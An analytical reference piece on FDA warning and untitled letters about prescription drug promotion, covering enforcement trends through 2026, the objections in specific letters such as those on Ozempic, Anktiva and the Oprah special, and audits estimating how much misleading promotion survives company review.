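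Also on September 9, the FDA sent 58 warning letters over advertising for compounded drugs, including versions of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. With the 61 letters to manufacturers, that makes 119, roughly the "approximately 100 cease-and-desist letters" in the FDA announcement. The agency also announced "thousands" of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements. These went to drug companies generally, whether or not the FDA had found anything wrong with their promotion, so they don't belong in these counts.

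The pace has been slower since, though still far above that of 2024. In March 2026, Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* projected more than 50 letters for the year. *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (Levy and Koblitz, 2026) counted 21 untitled letters by late July, a rate of fewer than 40 a year. The broadest count grew separately, as RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* reports another batch of letters in 2026 to more than two dozen telehealth companies selling compounded GLP-1 drugs.

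### Why the numbers swing

Better compliance may explain part of the long decline. The health department's inspector general suggested in 1999 that companies had become more familiar with the rules and were breaking them by accident less often. Nguyen and colleagues add that letters may rise after a rule changes and fall once companies understand the new rule. The late 1990s fit this pattern, since FDA guidance made more television advertising possible in 1997.

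Companies are unlikely to have learned quickly enough to explain the drop from 69 letters in 2001 to 27 in 2002. A better explanation is that from November 2001 the health department made the FDA send every draft letter to its chief counsel for approval. Untitled letters fell from 65 in 2001 to 26 in 2002 and 8 in 2006. Warning letters rose after 2002, reaching 15 in 2005. The FDA said it was pursuing fewer but legally stronger cases. In 2009 it limited the chief counsel's review to selected letters, and the numbers rose again.

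The agency also has reason to be cautious because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising that does not mislead, which gives a company grounds to fight an objection to a literally true statement. Brennan notes that the downturn coincided with two court rulings against restrictions on such speech and with the FDA's settlement of another case over off-label marketing. Pink Sheet also lists free-speech litigation as a possible cause of the low count in 2015, along with the time staff spent on guidance documents.

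This could well have discouraged letters about implied claims, where the FDA has to show what an audience would infer. It is a less convincing explanation where an ad gives a plainly false number or omits a warning, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. It also can't explain the surge in September 2025, when the FDA sent dozens of letters without waiting for the courts to give it more latitude. Several lawyers argue that the crackdown is unconstitutional, including Morgan (2025) in *Proscriptions for Prescription Drug Ads Can’t Surmount First Amendment Hurdles*.

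Staffing limits how much OPDP can read, which probably helps explain why letters did not keep up with filings. But in 2025 the number of letters rose while staffing fell. *Are Bigger Ad Policy Changes Coming* (Sutter, 2025) reported in April that layoffs had hit the office hard, and five months later the office had the busiest day in its recent history. Staff outside OPDP may have done some of the work. According to Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising*, the September letters went out on behalf of the director of the FDA's drug center, whereas OPDP had traditionally signed its own.

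A new rule made some television advertisements easier to fault. Since November 2024, companies have had to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral" way, and 42 of the 74 letters to manufacturers in 2025 concerned television. However, the FDA sent hardly any letters in the nearly ten months that the rule was in force before September 9.

Political priority fits the timing much better. On September 9, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the FDA to enforce the advertising law, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*. The agency announced its crackdown and sent the letters the same day. Even the FDA's separate center for biologics, which handles vaccines, sent a letter that day about the flu vaccine FluMist. The center had not posted one since 2018, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and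 Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025).

The number of letters the FDA sends depends less on who is president than on what his officials decide to pursue. Nguyen and colleagues found large differences between administrations, with yearly averages of 122 letters in Clinton's second term, 30 under Bush and 42 in Obama's first three years. But letters fell by half within Clinton's second term, and Trump's two terms have included some of the lowest counts on record, in 2017 and 2018, and the highest in more than two decades.

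### Was the FDA too lax, or is it now too strict?

Drug advertising cannot have become 12 times worse on September 9, since many of the advertisements were already running and the FDA had not objected to them. Either the agency had overlooked violations for years, or it had started objecting to things it used to accept. In either case, the five letters of 2024 were poor evidence that advertising had few problems that year. If the FDA changed its standard, the 74 letters of 2025 are also poor evidence of how much misconduct there was by the old one.

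The FDA itself thinks it had been overlooking violations. In its September announcement, it called its enforcement over the past few decades "increasingly lax and reactive". It sent fewer letters while filings grew, which supports the charge that it was doing less.

The announcement overstates the drop, though. It says the FDA used to send "more than a hundred warning letters each year", compared with one in 2023 and none in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues' figures show that the promotion office sent at most 15 warning letters a year between 1997 and 2011. Nearly all of the hundred or more were untitled letters, and the office still sent four of those in 2023 and five in 2024. A fair comparison counts both kinds of letter, and that total still fell sharply, from 162 in 1998 to five in 2024.

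Its evidence that violations are now "widespread" is weaker. The announcement cites a 2024 review to say that only 33% of drug companies' social media posts mention potential harms, and that 88% of advertisements for top-selling drugs come from people and organizations that don't follow the fair balance guidelines. AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning Letters Cracking Down on Misleading Drug Advertisements* (2025) traced the first figure to social media activity in 2013 and 2014 and the second to YouTube videos from September 2009. In *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, Levy (2025) points out that the FDA would not let a drug company rely on evidence like this, and doubts that the companies receiving the letters were responsible for all the material in those studies.

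Levy also asks what the FDA's letters were about if, as the agency says, misleading advertisements were rare when it sent more than a hundred letters a year. Both statements can be true, because frequent letters could have kept most companies honest. But someone who sees many letters as a sign of good behavior needs further evidence to treat the many letters of 2025 as proof of bad behavior.

The best argument that the FDA has moved its threshold comes from an article for drug manufacturers by the law firm Sidley. In early 2026 OPDP objected to a video that said a diabetes drug had "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class, because viewers might conclude that it was the better drug. In 2005 the FDA had considered a very similar claim, "No other antihistamine is approved to treat more allergies than Zyrtec". It objected to other parts of that advertisement, but wrote that it had no objection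 to truthful, non-misleading statements about approved uses.

Some evidence supports the FDA's new position. Sidley itself mentions an OPDP experiment with advertisements for an invented drug, in which comparing approved uses led people to think the drug worked better. The effect appeared only in the video advertisements, not the print ones, and the researchers concluded only that such comparisons could mislead. That seems a reasonable basis for changing a policy, but a weak one for accusing a company of breaking the law without first announcing the change.

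Sidley also complains that the FDA seems to examine advertisements for approved drugs more often and more strictly than those for unapproved copies. The 2025 letter counts suggest the opposite. More than 120 of the letters went to companies other than manufacturers, and sellers of compounded drugs received more warning letters on September 9 than manufacturers did all year. Sidley could still be right about advertisements that the FDA sent no letter about, since social media contains many of them.

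King & Spalding describes another break with past policy. Two of the 2025 warning letters concerned an Oprah Winfrey television special on weight loss drugs, in which company executives and paid medical consultants appeared. The manufacturers had not sponsored the program, and the consultants seemed to be speaking for themselves. The FDA still held the manufacturers responsible for the consultants' statements, which no review committee could have approved beforehand.

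Other letters fit both readings. In July 2026 OPDP objected to a video suggesting that patients could use an inhaled cystic fibrosis drug "anywhere", although the instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions. Levy and Koblitz consider this letter filler, sent to keep up the pace of letters. They note that a code on the video suggests the company had been using it since 2022. If OPDP is right, patients had been seeing a misleading video for about four years, whereas Levy and Koblitz's view implies that the company received a letter about a harmless video mainly because the FDA was looking for material to object to.

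Either way, the company's reviewers have a practical problem, because they learn what the FDA will accept partly from its past letters. A committee that approved the claim about "the most FDA-approved uses" could have consulted the 2005 Zyrtec letter during its review.

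## What FDA letters object to

In recent letters to drug manufacturers, the FDA raises eight main objections. It objects when companies leave out or play down risks, distract viewers during the major statement, overstate a benefit, or claim without support that a drug beats its competitors. It also objects when they present survival figures from trials that had no comparison group, suggest a broader use than the approved one, make a drug look easier to take than it is, or fail to file the promotional piece with the agency. Many letters include several of these objections.

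### Television commercials and everything else

Of the 74 letters manufacturers received in 2025, 42 concerned television advertisements and 16 concerned promotion to health professionals, according to King & Spalding. The others concerned material such as interviews, web pages, sponsored links and social media posts.

The FDA's objections differ a good deal by medium. King & Spalding's *Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters* lists the alleged violations letter by letter. In 30 of the 42 television letters, the FDA objected to how the advertisement presented the major statement, and in only four to the omission of a specific risk. A reviewer who checked only that the script included the important risks would have found nothing wrong in the other 38. In 15 letters, the FDA alleged that a piece promoted a drug with no risk information at all,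 and none of those pieces was a television commercial. The FDA objected to claims from trials without a comparison group in seven of the 16 letters about professional promotion, but in none of that year's purely consumer letters.

The 42 letters show what the FDA chose to pursue and are not a random sample of drug promotion, or even of misleading drug promotion. Television's dominance is unsurprising because the president's memorandum of September 9, 2025 was about consumer advertising. Television's 57% share of the letters is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of all misleading promotion.

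### Risks left out, played down or drowned out

In May 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Sprout Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2025), about an Instagram post by the company's chief executive, Cindy Eckert. The post promoted Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire, and the FDA noted that people had complained about it through the Bad Ad program. Eckert called Addyi "the Sex Pill for Women" and didn't mention its risks, although its label has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. According to Covington & Burling's summary of the letter, the FDA reasoned that praising a drug while leaving out its risks makes it seem safer than it is. The post also left out the limits on who should take Addyi. The drug is for certain premenopausal women whose low desire causes distress and, according to its label, is not for enhancing sexual performance.

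OPDP can raise this objection even when a piece doesn't look like an advertisement. In December 2025 it objected to two Microsoft Teams backgrounds, the pictures that appear behind a person on a video call. The backgrounds promoted the cancer drug Tevimbra for "certain upper GI cancers" but didn't mention any of its risks.

Companies can also mention risks but downplay them. A patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys told readers that "most side effects will resolve over time". In its March 2026 letter, OPDP objected that some of the drug's side effects are serious and occasionally fatal, and that between 8% and 22% of patients in the clinical data stopped treatment because of adverse reactions. According to Covington, the brochure cited a general American Cancer Society article on targeted therapy for the claim. Anyone who checked the article would have found that it did not support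 the claim for Alymsys.

A television ad can state every risk and still distract viewers from them. In a December 2025 letter about the cholesterol drug Nexlizet, OPDP objected to cartoon "lipid lurkers" that swim through an artery, do flips and talk to one another during the major statement of risks. It alleged that they interfere with viewers' understanding of those risks. In other letters that year, the FDA objected to dancing, romantic meetings, quick zooms and fast music. In several, it also alleged that the company had not presented the risks in speech and on-screen text at the same time, a format the FDA calls dual modality.

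A reviewer can check dual modality with a stopwatch and a transcript. Distraction is much harder to judge, since a television advertisement has to show something while the voiceover lists the risks. In two letters about the ADHD drug Qelbree, the FDA objected to scenes of happy, smiling people, which appear in most drug commercials. The FDA may well be right that such scenes distract from the warnings, but a committee can't tell from these letters how many smiling scenes or scene changes are too many. A company could find out more by showing the advertisement to patients and asking which risks they remember.

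### Benefits the evidence does not support

Some advertisements overstate a drug's benefit by using figures from the wrong group of patients. A television advertisement for Johnson & Johnson's Tremfya, a treatment for inflammatory bowel disease, claimed that about one in two patients were in remission at one year and at two years. Covington & Burling report that OPDP objected in February 2026 because these figures came from people who had already responded to the drug in the first 12 weeks. About 38% to 39% of patients had not responded and never entered the longer study. Of 100 people who start Tremfya, about 61 would reach the longer study and about 31 would be in remission after a year. The true figure could be somewhat higher if some of the other 39 improved later, but a new patient should not expect a one-in-two chance of remission. OPDP said the two-year study was narrower still, including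 only people who had done well in the one-year study.

The website for Niktimvo, a treatment for a complication of transplants, reported that 75% of people "experienced a response". Of the 79 patients, 59 had responded, all of them partially. The site defined "partial" and "complete" response, but OPDP did not think the definitions corrected the impression that patients had responded completely.

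Other overstatements are entirely visual. A video for Turalio, which treats a rare joint tumor, showed before-and-after images of a patient gardening. In November 2025, OPDP objected that the images suggested every patient would recover completely and return to daily life without limits, which the trial's response rate did not support. The company had included a line saying that outcomes may vary. OPDP's reading seems harsh, since most viewers know that advertisers choose their best cases, but someone with a disabling tumor may be more likely than most to believe that the images show a typical result. Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) suggests that companies could challenge some of OPDP's recent interpretations in court, including objections to taglines and imagery that do not match the clinical results.

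The best example of a superiority claim is the video that called Ozempic "the GLP-1 with the most FDA-approved uses". An actor in a bright orange shirt plays Ozempic, and another in dull gray plays "other GLP-1s". A man named Stan reads Ozempic's approved uses from cue cards and tells the man in gray that he doesn't have as many. The man in gray asks whether Ozempic can do a bird impression, then imitates a brown sicklebill.

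In its February 2026 letter, the FDA objected that the video as a whole presented Ozempic as the better drug, though it did not dispute the number of approved uses. The trials behind the heart and kidney uses had compared Ozempic with a placebo, so they could not show that it worked better than other GLP-1s. The FDA thought that the bird call made the competitors seem unworthy of serious discussion and that the shirts reinforced the message. It also objected that the claim implied everyone with type 2 diabetes could benefit from all the uses, although two of them require heart or kidney disease as well.

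The argument from the trials is strong. The argument from the shirts would be weak on its own, and taken literally it would require a company to choose its competitors' clothes as well as its own. But the shirts, joke and script all create the same impression, and a reviewer who read only the sentence about approved uses would miss it.

"Only" claims are easier to check if the reviewer looks beyond the drug's own label. The Nexlizet advertisement claimed that one of its ingredients was the only nonstatin proven to reduce heart attacks in people who can't take recommended statin treatment. OPDP pointed to other approved drugs for such patients. Lucemyra's website claimed that it was the only approved non-opioid medicine for opioid withdrawal, although the FDA had approved other products with the same active ingredient. Such a claim can become false when a competitor wins approval, even if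 the company's own label doesn't change. Companies that keep a library of approved claims therefore need to track competitors' approvals as well as expiry dates.

### Survival figures with nothing to compare them to

The FDA approved the bladder cancer drug Anktiva based on a single-arm trial, in which every patient gets the drug. The trial measured how many patients' tumors disappeared and for how long. The drug's maker, Altor BioScience, went beyond these measures on its web pages, reporting that 84% of the patients who responded had avoided bladder removal surgery at 36 months and that "disease-specific overall survival" was 99%.

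In January 2026 the FDA objected that the trial could not show that Anktiva caused either result. Suppose 84 out of 100 treated patients keep their bladders for three years. If 80 out of 100 similar patients would have kept theirs without the drug, it saved four bladders, but if only 40 would have, it saved 44. A single-arm trial produces the same 84% in both cases. Looking only at patients who responded makes the drug's effect even harder to judge, because they may have had milder disease to begin with.

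Tumors seldom disappear without treatment, so a single-arm trial can give good evidence that a drug shrank them. Such a trial gives weaker evidence that a drug helped patients live longer or avoid surgery, because those outcomes depend much more on how the disease would have developed anyway.

Altor had put a footnote on both pages advising readers to interpret the results "with caution" because the trial had a single arm. The FDA decided the footnote did not help, because the trial could not support the claim however carefully a reader interpreted it. The FDA had sent Altor a letter about similar claims in September 2025, but the company kept making them.

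The FDA raises the same objection even when a disclaimer is much franker. On its website for the cancer drug Lytgobi, Taiho Oncology warned doctors that a single-arm study "may not adequately characterize" such outcomes and that the results might not be interpretable. OPDP still found the page misleading, although this warning was nearly the same as the FDA's own argument. On March 9, 2026, the FDA's biologics center sent four more letters of this kind. In one, it objected to the headline "19.7% of patients were alive at 5-year follow-up" for the cancer treatment Amtagvi, although the company had added that no conclusions could be drawn.

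I think the FDA is right to object to survival figures from single-arm trials in headlines, because a company has little reason to put one there unless it hopes readers will credit the drug for the survival. I'm less sure it is right to object to a true figure in the body of a page for specialists, with its limitations stated beside it. Cancer specialists know what a single-arm trial is, and for a rare disease there may be no better data. Research on how oncologists interpret such pages would help settle this.

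### Wider uses and easier instructions

The claim in these letters that went furthest beyond a drug's approved use was also about Anktiva. The FDA had approved Anktiva for one type of bladder cancer, in combination with another treatment, BCG. In January 2026 Patrick Soon-Shiong, executive chairman of Altor's parent company ImmunityBio, said on a podcast that the drug "actually can treat all cancers" and could prevent cancer in people exposed to radiation.

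The warning letter, FDA's *ImmunityBio, Inc* (2026), compares these statements with the label and the trial. It notes that bladder cancer accounts for only 4.2% of new cancer cases, and the approved type for fewer still. The company had stopped its study of Anktiva without BCG early because the drug did not seem to be working. Soon-Shiong also described injecting Anktiva under the skin, and a television advertisement showed a patient receiving an injection in the arm. The label allows Anktiva to be given only into the bladder and expressly rules out injection. This was the third letter about Anktiva in about six months.

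A July 2026 letter, at the other extreme, concerned Sanofi's emails to health professionals about Beyfortus, which protects babies against the respiratory virus RSV. The emails referred to "RSV disease", whereas the FDA had approved Beyfortus for preventing RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. They also gave the full approved use. Levy and Koblitz object that the FDA is reading claims too literally and that doctors are unlikely to prescribe based on an email alone. The FDA had a point, because the wording was broader than the label, but the error seems trivial beside a claim to treat all cancers. Comparing the claims with the labels would catch both errors but wouldn't show how serious each one was.

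Companies can also suggest a wider use without stating it. In the May 2026 letter to QOL Medical, OPDP objected to emails that asked doctors whether they had patients with unresolved "IBS-like symptoms". The emails promoted Sucraid, which treats a rare enzyme deficiency and is not approved for irritable bowel syndrome (IBS). The question doesn't say that Sucraid treats IBS, but a busy doctor could easily infer it.

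Several letters from 2026 concern claims about how easy a drug is to take. In a television advertisement for Vyvgart Hytrulo, which treats a nerve disorder and a muscle-weakening disease, a man on a mountain calls the injection "travel ready", and a woman is at a party in a stadium parking lot. OPDP compared these scenes with the approved instructions. Patients have to leave the drug on a clean, flat surface for 30 minutes to warm up, gather a safety needle, alcohol swab and sharps container, wash their hands, inject into the abdomen and dispose of the syringe properly. In a second advertisement, a golfer says he can take his weekly injection in about 30 seconds, but that excludes the preparation, which takes at least 30 minutes.

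OPDP dismissed a line of small text telling viewers to see the instructions. A patient could travel with the drug and still follow every step, so the objection depends on how literally viewers take the scenery. A January 2026 letter about Neffy, a nasal spray for severe allergic reactions, is more convincing. The advertisement showed people carrying the device outside its blister pack, contrary to the instructions. Each device works only once, so someone who copied the advertisement could set it off by accident and have nothing to use in an emergency.

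### Unfiled promotion and the Oprah Winfrey special

ImmunityBio did not file the podcast with the FDA, although listeners could reach it through the company's website. In King & Spalding's list for 2025, the FDA cited a failure to file in eight of the ten warning letters and one of the 64 untitled letters. That failure may be part of why some of these cases drew warning letters, but most of the eight promotions also left out risks completely, so the list can't show which mattered more.

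Deciding what counts as a company's promotion is harder than checking whether the company filed a piece. The FDA took a broad view of promotion in its two letters about *An Oprah Special: Shame, Blame, and the Weight Loss Revolution*, a 42-minute program that ABC broadcast in March 2024. One executive each from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk appeared near the end, and two doctors who were paid consultants to the companies talked about the drugs at length.

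One of the doctors, Amanda Velazquez, said that the side effects had "gotten overhyped" and were "mild to moderate in the research studies". She also said there had been "a lot of hype" about pancreatitis, gallbladder complications and thyroid cancer. In its letter to Lilly, *Eli Lilly and Company* (2025), the FDA responded by citing the label for Zepbound, Lilly's weight loss drug. In trials, up to 6.7% of patients taking Zepbound stopped permanently because of adverse reactions, compared with 3.4% on placebo, and the label describes the stomach and bowel reactions as sometimes severe. The FDA added that the program spent only about four minutes on risks and left out several serious ones, including acute kidney injury. The program also didn't mention that people with MEN 2, an inherited condition that can cause thyroid tumors, must not take these drugs.

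The FDA's objection to Velazquez's statement was stronger on pancreatitis than on thyroid cancer. She had said that human studies did not show the drugs causing these complications. On thyroid cancer, the FDA conceded that current data can neither establish nor exclude a causal link, which is close to her position, and it relied on the boxed warning to call her statement misleading. On pancreatitis, the labels describe fatal cases in patients taking this class of drug.

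The second letter, FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2025), makes nearly the same argument about Wegovy, Ozempic and Victoza. In both letters, the FDA described the doctors as "paid consultants (representatives)", thereby attributing the same sentences to two competing companies. Bloomberg Law's *Oprah, Morgan Freeman in Crosshairs of FDA Drug Ad Crackdown* reports that Novo Nordisk replied that it had not placed, requested or sponsored the special. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* singled out these two letters as the most worrying for manufacturers, because the FDA expected them to file someone else's program and send out corrections.

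The FDA has some reason to look beyond whether a company sponsored a doctor's remarks. Otherwise, a company could pay doctors as consultants and benefit from praise that its committee would never approve. But paying a doctor doesn't give the company control over what the doctor says to Oprah Winfrey. If the FDA applies its view widely, companies will have to train their consultants much as they train sales representatives, or keep them off television.

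The agency also cited its own earlier advice. Lilly had received FDA comments on draft promotion for Mounjaro, its diabetes drug, in June 2022, and Novo Nordisk had received comments on drafts for the three drugs on seven dates from 2010 to 2021. Those comments make it harder for the companies to claim they didn't know, though citing them may make other companies more cautious about asking for comments.

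### Sellers of compounded drugs

The FDA sent a separate set of letters to compounding pharmacies and telehealth companies, and many of these letters were about more basic problems. These companies were advertising products that the FDA had never approved. The agency objected when they called the products "generic" versions of approved drugs, said they had the "same active ingredient", or used phrases such as "clinically proven". In letters sent in March 2026, it also objected that telehealth companies had put their own names on the products, as if they had made them.

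In one of the September 2025 letters, the FDA told the telehealth company Hims that its claims implied its products were the same as an approved drug. According to Fortune (2025), Hims replied that it states on its website and in its customer materials that the FDA has not approved or evaluated compounded treatments. As with the manufacturers, the disagreement is partly about whether a disclaimer can correct the main message. The claim "same active ingredient" may be true, but customers could conclude from it that the compounded product has been tested as thoroughly as the original.

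For a reviewer, the main difference is that a compounded product has no FDA-approved label. Checking its claims against the brand-name drug's label could make things worse, because the mistake is to assume that this label applies to the compounded product. Neither set of letters describes the review a piece went through before publication, so they can't show that manufacturers' committees work better than whatever checks the other sellers had.

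### The plan to end "adequate provision"

A print advertisement must include a brief summary of the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness, which generally covers every risk on the label. A television or radio advertisement can give the major statement instead if it makes "adequate provision" for people to get the full label. FDA guidance drafted in 1997 and finalized in 1999 lets a company do this by directing the audience to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement and their doctor or pharmacist.

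The option to point viewers elsewhere for the full summary has been in the regulations since 1969, but it became practical only with the 1997 guidance, which made most television drug advertising practical too. The US health department now calls the option a "loophole" that lets companies withhold safety information. The planned rule would require drug companies to include the full summary in the advertisement itself. Latham & Watkins warn that this could amount to a ban on broadcast drug advertising. At about 150 spoken words a minute, even a 1,000-word summary would take nearly seven minutes to read out, and many summaries run to several pages.

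The FDA planned to publish its proposal in December 2026. The public will then normally have 60 to 90 days to comment before the agency can issue a final rule, so companies can expect to use the existing option into 2027. The FDA could still propose a shorter summary for broadcast, and it has not explained how the change would apply to social media.

The 2025 letters offer only limited support for the plan. In most of the television letters, the FDA objects that viewers could not take in the major risks, and several more minutes of warnings could make that worse. However, the letters are a poor guide to what viewers lose under adequate provision, because the FDA can't object when a company leaves out minor risks that the rule lets it omit. A short, clear summary written for television might serve viewers better than either the current rule or a full list of risks.

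### What it takes to find each problem

The hardest problems in these letters come from the promotion as a whole rather than any one sentence. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Gimme Shelter* (2026) makes the same point about a run of letters from spring 2026, in which OPDP judged net impression and repeatedly rejected disclaimers as a cure. A claim checker that compares one statement at a time with the label could find the wrong cancer or the wrong route of injection, but it could not assess a visual detail such as an orange shirt, because the label contains nothing to compare it with.

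The table, made for this reference, sorts the objections by what a reviewer needs in order to find them. The ratings are judgments based on the letters above, and other examples of the same objection may be easier or harder to find.

| Objection | Can comparing a sentence with the label find it? | Does it take the whole piece? | Does it take judgment about the audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks omitted | No, because there is no sentence to compare | Yes, checked against the label's list of risks | Sometimes, to decide which risks matter most |
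| Risks played down | Often, if the label has figures on severity | Yes, to compare prominence | Yes |
| Distracting major statement | No | Yes, with pictures and sound | Yes |
| Overstated benefit in figures | Often, if the label describes the patients and the trial | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Overstated benefit in images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported superiority | Only if explicit, and "only" claims need other drugs' labels too | Yes, if implied | Yes, if implied |
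| Efficacy claims from single-arm studies | Usually, if the reviewer knows what the trial design can show | Seldom, since the FDA rejects most disclaimers | Yes, to judge whether specialists need the same protection |
| Broadened indication | Usually, if explicit | Yes, if implied or if the full use appears elsewhere | Sometimes |
| Oversimplified instructions | Partly, using the approved instructions for use | Yes, if the scenes carry the message | Yes, to judge how literally people take them |
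| Failure to file | No, it takes the filing records | No | No, but someone must decide whether the piece is the company's promotion |

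## How many misleading claims survive review

Researchers have audited published drug promotion since at least 1975 and have usually found many problems. In a 2011 study of leading US medical journals, about half of the drug advertisements broke at least one FDA rule. Researchers can use audits like this to estimate roughly how much promotion that is misleading by their standards reaches doctors and patients, but they can't tell how much the review committees stopped because they never see the drafts.

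### Journal advertisements from November 2008

Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues (2011), in *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines*, collected every prescription drug advertisement that ran in 12 prominent US journals during one month. After removing duplicates and six advertisements that gave only a drug's name, they had 83. At least two of three researchers judged each one against 21 features that the FDA treats as misleading and settled disagreements by discussion.

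Of the 83 advertisements, 15 (18.1%) had none of the 21 features and 41 (49.4%) had at least one. The judges could not classify the other 27 (32.5%), often because the advertisement cited no source they could look up. More than 40% of all 83 cited "data on file", meaning the company's own unpublished data.

One advertisement for a drug for advanced lung cancer showed a healthy-looking man who seemed to be windsurfing on the open sea. Another, for a leukemia drug, left out the evidence on the standard drugs, which were available as generics. Advertisements for cancer and blood disease drugs made up about half of the sample, and 26 of the 43 violated at least one item.

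These advertisements came from established manufacturers and appeared in some of the most visible medical journals, so company committees had probably approved nearly all of them, though the researchers didn't check.

### Television, mailings and brochures

*Content analysis of false and misleading claims in television advertising* (Faerber and Kreling, 2014) examined a random sample of commercials shown during national news broadcasts from 2008 to 2010. It compared the most emphasized claim in each commercial with the evidence. Of 84 claims for prescription drugs, 43% were true, 55% were potentially misleading and 2% were false.

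Ads for nonprescription drugs did worse. *Systematic Assessment of True, Misleading and False Claims in Advertisements* (Faerber, 2012), the dissertation behind the article, found that 23% of their claims were true and 17% were false. The article's abstract gives 7% false, but then the categories add up to only 91%. *TV drug ads* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reported that six out of 10 claims could mislead viewers, a figure that combines prescription and nonprescription drugs.

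The "potentially misleading" category included claims that exaggerated or omitted something important, as well as opinions and lifestyle associations. The Tan Sheet's *OTC Ad Study May Overstate “Misleading” Claims* reported that C. Lee Peeler, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, disagreed with this classification. His objection is reasonable, because some of the 55% probably misled hardly anyone. But the researchers judged only one claim per commercial, so a commercial could pass even if its pictures distracted viewers from the risks.

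A later US audit, *Direct-to-Consumer Broadcast Advertisements for Pharmaceuticals* (Klara, Kim and Ross, 2018), covered 97 television commercials from January 2015 to July 2016 and found that few complied fully with FDA guidelines. Thirteen, all for diabetes drugs, suggested unapproved uses (losing weight or lowering blood pressure). Yet Public Citizen, which cites this audit in its *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026), concedes there that consumer advertisements largely follow the guidelines. Both can be true if most commercials follow most of the guidelines but not all of them.

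The best recent evidence is a Norwegian study, *Written drug promotion from pharmaceutical companies to general practitioners* (Almås, Stangebye and colleagues, 2025), which checked claims in mailings to family doctors against the cited sources and Norwegian law. The share of claims that were correct and clinically relevant rose from 48% in 2004 to 56% in 2012 and 78% in 2023–24.

Most of the other 22% in the latest period (17 of 78 claims) were not misleading in the ordinary sense. Some were too vague to mean anything, some reported a laboratory measure of doubtful importance to patients, and some cited a source that the researchers couldn't obtain. The share of claims that were false, or that exaggerated or left out something obvious, fell from 19% to 12% to 4%. The researchers found no false claims in the latest mailings.

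Norwegian companies must now send promotional material to the regulator before using it, and the regulator has more resources for enforcement. Either change could have helped. Companies also send fewer mailings, down from about 39 per participating doctor per month in 2004 to about three in 2023–24, and a few are easier to get right.

Older audits give widely different results. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* (Othman, Vitry and Roughead, 2009) reviewed 24 studies from 26 countries. In Australia, researchers called 31% of advertisements misleading in studies published in 1986 and 1987, 16% in 1989 and 8% in 1994. A different researcher led the 1994 study, so the change of judge may explain part of the last drop. In an Indian study, three experts found fault with all ten advertisements they saw.

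Some audits count claims instead of advertisements. *A Critical Analysis of Claims and Their Authenticity* (Randhawa, Singh and colleagues, 2015) examined 209 claims in 50 brochures that sales representatives had left at one Indian hospital, and rated 46% true, 21% false, and the rest vague, exaggerated or controversial. One brochure claimed a drug was better than quetiapine but cited a study that had not tested quetiapine.

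Two German audits mostly checked whether required information was present. Philipp and Seifert (2024), in *Legal and scientific deficiencies of drug advertisements on German television*, found that none of 52 commercials mentioned side effects, not counting the standard spoken and written warning about them. They excluded that warning because it was missing from some of the online copies they used. Only 34 of the commercials were for drugs, and none was for a prescription drug, since Germany bans advertising those to the public. *Drug advertisements in daily newspapers* (2025) reports that advertisements in a Hannover newspaper included the required information 52% of the time. It used a separate category for undecidable cases because the legal wording was so loose.

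*Quality Assessment of Medical Institutions' Websites Regarding Prescription Drug Misuse*, a 2025 Japanese audit, covers 87 websites that promoted diabetes drugs for weight loss, 83% of which exaggerated. However, the websites belonged to clinics, so drug company committees would not have reviewed them.

| Audit | Material and its date | What the judges checked | Result | Had a company committee approved it? |
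|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korenstein and colleagues | 83 US journal advertisements, 2008 | 21 FDA items | 49.4% broke at least one | Probably, but unchecked |
| Faerber and Kreling | 84 US prescription drug commercials, 2008–2010 | Main claim against evidence | 55% potentially misleading, 2% false | Probably, but unchecked |
| Klara and colleagues | 97 US commercials, 2015–2016 | FDA guidelines | Few fully compliant | Probably, but unchecked |
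| Almås and colleagues | 78 claims in Norwegian mailings, 2023–24 | Cited sources and Norwegian law | 22% not both correct and relevant | Unknown |
| Othman and colleagues | Journal advertisements in 24 studies, published 1975–2006 | Varied | From 8% misleading in one study to all ten in another | Unknown |
| Randhawa and colleagues | 209 claims in Indian brochures, 2014 | Cited sources and textbooks | 21% false | Unknown |
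| Philipp and Seifert | 52 German commercials, 2022 | Required information | 58% stated what the product was for | Unknown |

### From published pieces to a catch rate

A committee's catch rate is the share of misleading drafts that it stops or corrects. Calculating it requires knowing how many drafts were misleading before review. Audits of published material don't show this, and neither do FDA letters or breach rulings by industry bodies in the UK and Sweden.

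Suppose the committee corrects every misleading draft it catches, and the company then uses the corrected version. Let d be the share of drafts that mislead and s the share of published pieces that still do. The committee has corrected the difference between them, so:

> catch rate = (d − s) / d = 1 − s/d

For the journal advertisements, s was 49.4%. If 80% of the drafts were misleading, the committees caught 38% of those. If only 50% were misleading, they caught about 1%. The highest possible catch rate was 50.6%, if every draft was misleading.

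That ceiling disappears if companies drop misleading drafts instead of correcting them. If a company writes 1,000 drafts, 990 of them misleading, and discards the 980 misleading ones its committee catches, it publishes 10 misleading pieces and 10 good ones. An auditor would find that half of the published pieces mislead, even though the committee caught 99% of the misleading drafts.

Dropping drafts shrinks the total as well as the number that mislead, which changes the formula:

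> catch rate = (d − s) / (d × (1 − s))

With s at 49.4%, this gives about twice the catch rate of the earlier formula.

| Share of drafts that mislead | Catch rate if the company corrects and uses them | Catch rate if the company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 60% | 18% | 35% |
| 80% | 38% | 76% |
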